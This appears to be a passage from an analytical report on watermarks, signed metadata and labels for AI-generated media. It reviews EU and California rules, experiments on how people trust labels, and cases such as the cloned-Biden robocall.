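Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe a technique or a performance threshold. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. According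 to Ropes & Gray, a law firm, that was the only extension it granted under Article 50. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for most audio, images and video, while fingerprints are optional. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

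The code requires marking to withstand ordinary changes as far as is technically feasible. This includes "survival of the analogue hole", for example when content is printed and scanned, audio is played and recorded, or a screen is filmed. Metadata can't survive any of these, so in practice meeting the requirement depends on the watermark.

Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, signatories can use their own tests, provided the conditions represent real-world use. One company could record a loudspeaker from 20 centimetres away and another from 3 metres, and both could report that their watermark survives. The code calls for signatories to demonstrate low error rates but sets no maximum. A common test would have to fix conditions such as recording distance and include unmarked recordings.

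The code's rules for AI providers mention recompression and changes of file format but not broadcasting. Signatories could therefore test only a single compression, even though a broadcast clip goes through several. The code encourages signatories that distribute content to the public to preserve metadata, but doesn't require them to.

People who publish deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them to the audience. For sound-only deepfakes, the code calls for a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. The disclaimer passes through a loudspeaker or telephone as well as the rest of the speech does, and listeners need no detector to hear it. But anyone can cut it off, and a recording of only the middle of a broadcast won't include it.

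The code also conflicts with some of Microsoft's advice. It requires a company to give the public access to its detection tool if the public may encounter its AI content. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn to defeat a watermark by repeatedly querying its detector, and recommend adding safeguards before giving the public access, such as several watermarks or separate keys. The code encourages companies to limit queries, which would slow such attacks. But the tools it requires will also give the public results based on a watermark alone. If the hash didn't match, Young and colleagues would reserve those results for investigators.

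California's AI Transparency Act covers more of the chain. As Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, AI providers must add a hidden disclosure from August 2026 that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what it reveals and, where feasible, keep it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders sold in the state must let users add provenance data to what they capture. Young and colleagues mention no test for re-recording or broadcast.

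The California rules for platforms could address much of the metadata loss described earlier, but they may also lead platforms to spread false information. Young and colleagues warn that "widely adopted" standards could include unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform might then display a false date or camera model alongside reliable signed information.

### How people read labels

Labels affect what people believe about the labelled item and about unlabelled items near it. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached warnings to some false news headlines but not others. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that had them, but participants rated headlines without a warning as more accurate than a control group did. Marking some true headlines as verified removed this effect, probably because participants could no longer assume that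 an unlabelled headline had passed a check.

AI labels could have the same side effect. In the earlier example, if a platform labelled the 90 AI clips with a readable mark, the 210 without one might become more believable. However, the experiment tested warnings about falsehood on text headlines, so AI labels on video could have a smaller effect.

A label that only describes how something was made can change whether people believe it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labeling headlines as AI-generated reduced belief in both true and false ones, by about a third as much as labeling them false did. This makes the reversal attack on the interview more worrying, because an accurate AI label for a trivial edit could reduce trust in a true statement.

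The most direct evidence on credentials comes from *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, who ran an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Provenance information often made participants doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media, confusing the reliability of the provenance record with the truth of the picture.

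That confusion matters for broadcast clips because ordinary transcoding can invalidate a credential. A red "invalid" warning on an accurate news report that has only been compressed could do more harm than showing no credential. The experiments were online, so they can't show how people would react after seeing such labels every day for years.

### AI media by phone and on television

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in that month's presidential primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later fined the consultant $6 million for falsifying the caller ID.

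A watermark from the voice generator might have helped someone who saved the call, but only if it survived the telephone network and the recipient knew which detector to use. Metadata would not have helped, because a phone call delivers only sound. Investigators instead traced the calls back through the phone companies.

The calls also had a form of signed provenance. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign caller ID information. According to the FCC, Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the network, gave them the highest rating, which is meant to show that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. The number belonged to someone else. The signature was valid, but Lingo hadn't properly checked what it was vouching for. A content credential can fail in the same way if its signer is careless.

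Microsoft's threat researchers reported in February 2024 that an Iranian group had interrupted streaming television services in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere in December 2023 and shown a fake news report with an apparently AI-generated presenter. A receiver that required the channel's signature on every segment could have rejected the substitute video, unless the attackers had gained access to the signing system. But if a viewer had filmed the report and posted it, the copy would have had no such signature, and people who saw it would have needed the channel to say publicly that the report wasn't its own.

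### Do imperfect marks help or create false confidence?

Imperfect marks can still be useful because many people who share AI content aren't trying to hide where it came from. They download a video, perhaps crop it, and post it again. A watermark that survives those steps lets a platform label many copies with little effort, even if a determined forger can remove it. In the earlier example, the detector finds 87 (32%) of the 270 AI clips that weren't deliberate deceptions. If it also had a low false-alarm rate, a platform could label those clips without reviewing each one by hand.

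Marks may also deter some misuse and help platforms moderate content. Young and colleagues assessed both possibilities across 14 kinds of risk, including harassment, fraud and disinformation. They expected that combining techniques could bring extra benefits, but that each technique would do little to reduce the harm from some of the risks. They published only this general conclusion from their internal analysis, with no estimate of how much misinformation marking would prevent.

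Critics reply that these benefits are greatest where the danger is smallest. According to Susser and colleagues, critics regard watermarks as brittle, ambiguous and politically ineffective, partly because people can run AI models themselves and leave the watermark out. Susser and colleagues largely accept this for judgements about single items, so they prefer to use watermarks to measure how much synthetic content a platform carries. But if an unknown share of AI tools add no watermark, counting watermarks can't measure the total amount of synthetic content, only the amount that is marked.

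A better system may also make its remaining errors more harmful. Young and colleagues describe this paradox for software that detects AI content without a watermark: the more reliable a detector seems, the more people trust it when it misses a fake. Watermarks could have the same effect, because a viewer who has seen hundreds of correct AI labels may take a missing label as proof that a clip is real.

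This danger comes mostly from how people interpret a missing mark, and platforms can reduce it while still using the marks they find. They can label a detected AI watermark, show where an edit was made when the credential records it, and avoid presenting "no watermark found" as reassurance. They can't remove it entirely, since the headline experiment suggests that people draw conclusions from a missing label even when nobody tells them to.

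A newsroom can check a clip more carefully than a platform that labels content automatically. If it receives a phone recording of what appears to be a television interview the night before an election, it can use a watermark or fingerprint to find the broadcast, compare the two from beginning to end, and call the broadcaster. If it finds no match, it still has to establish who filmed the clip and whether the interview took place.
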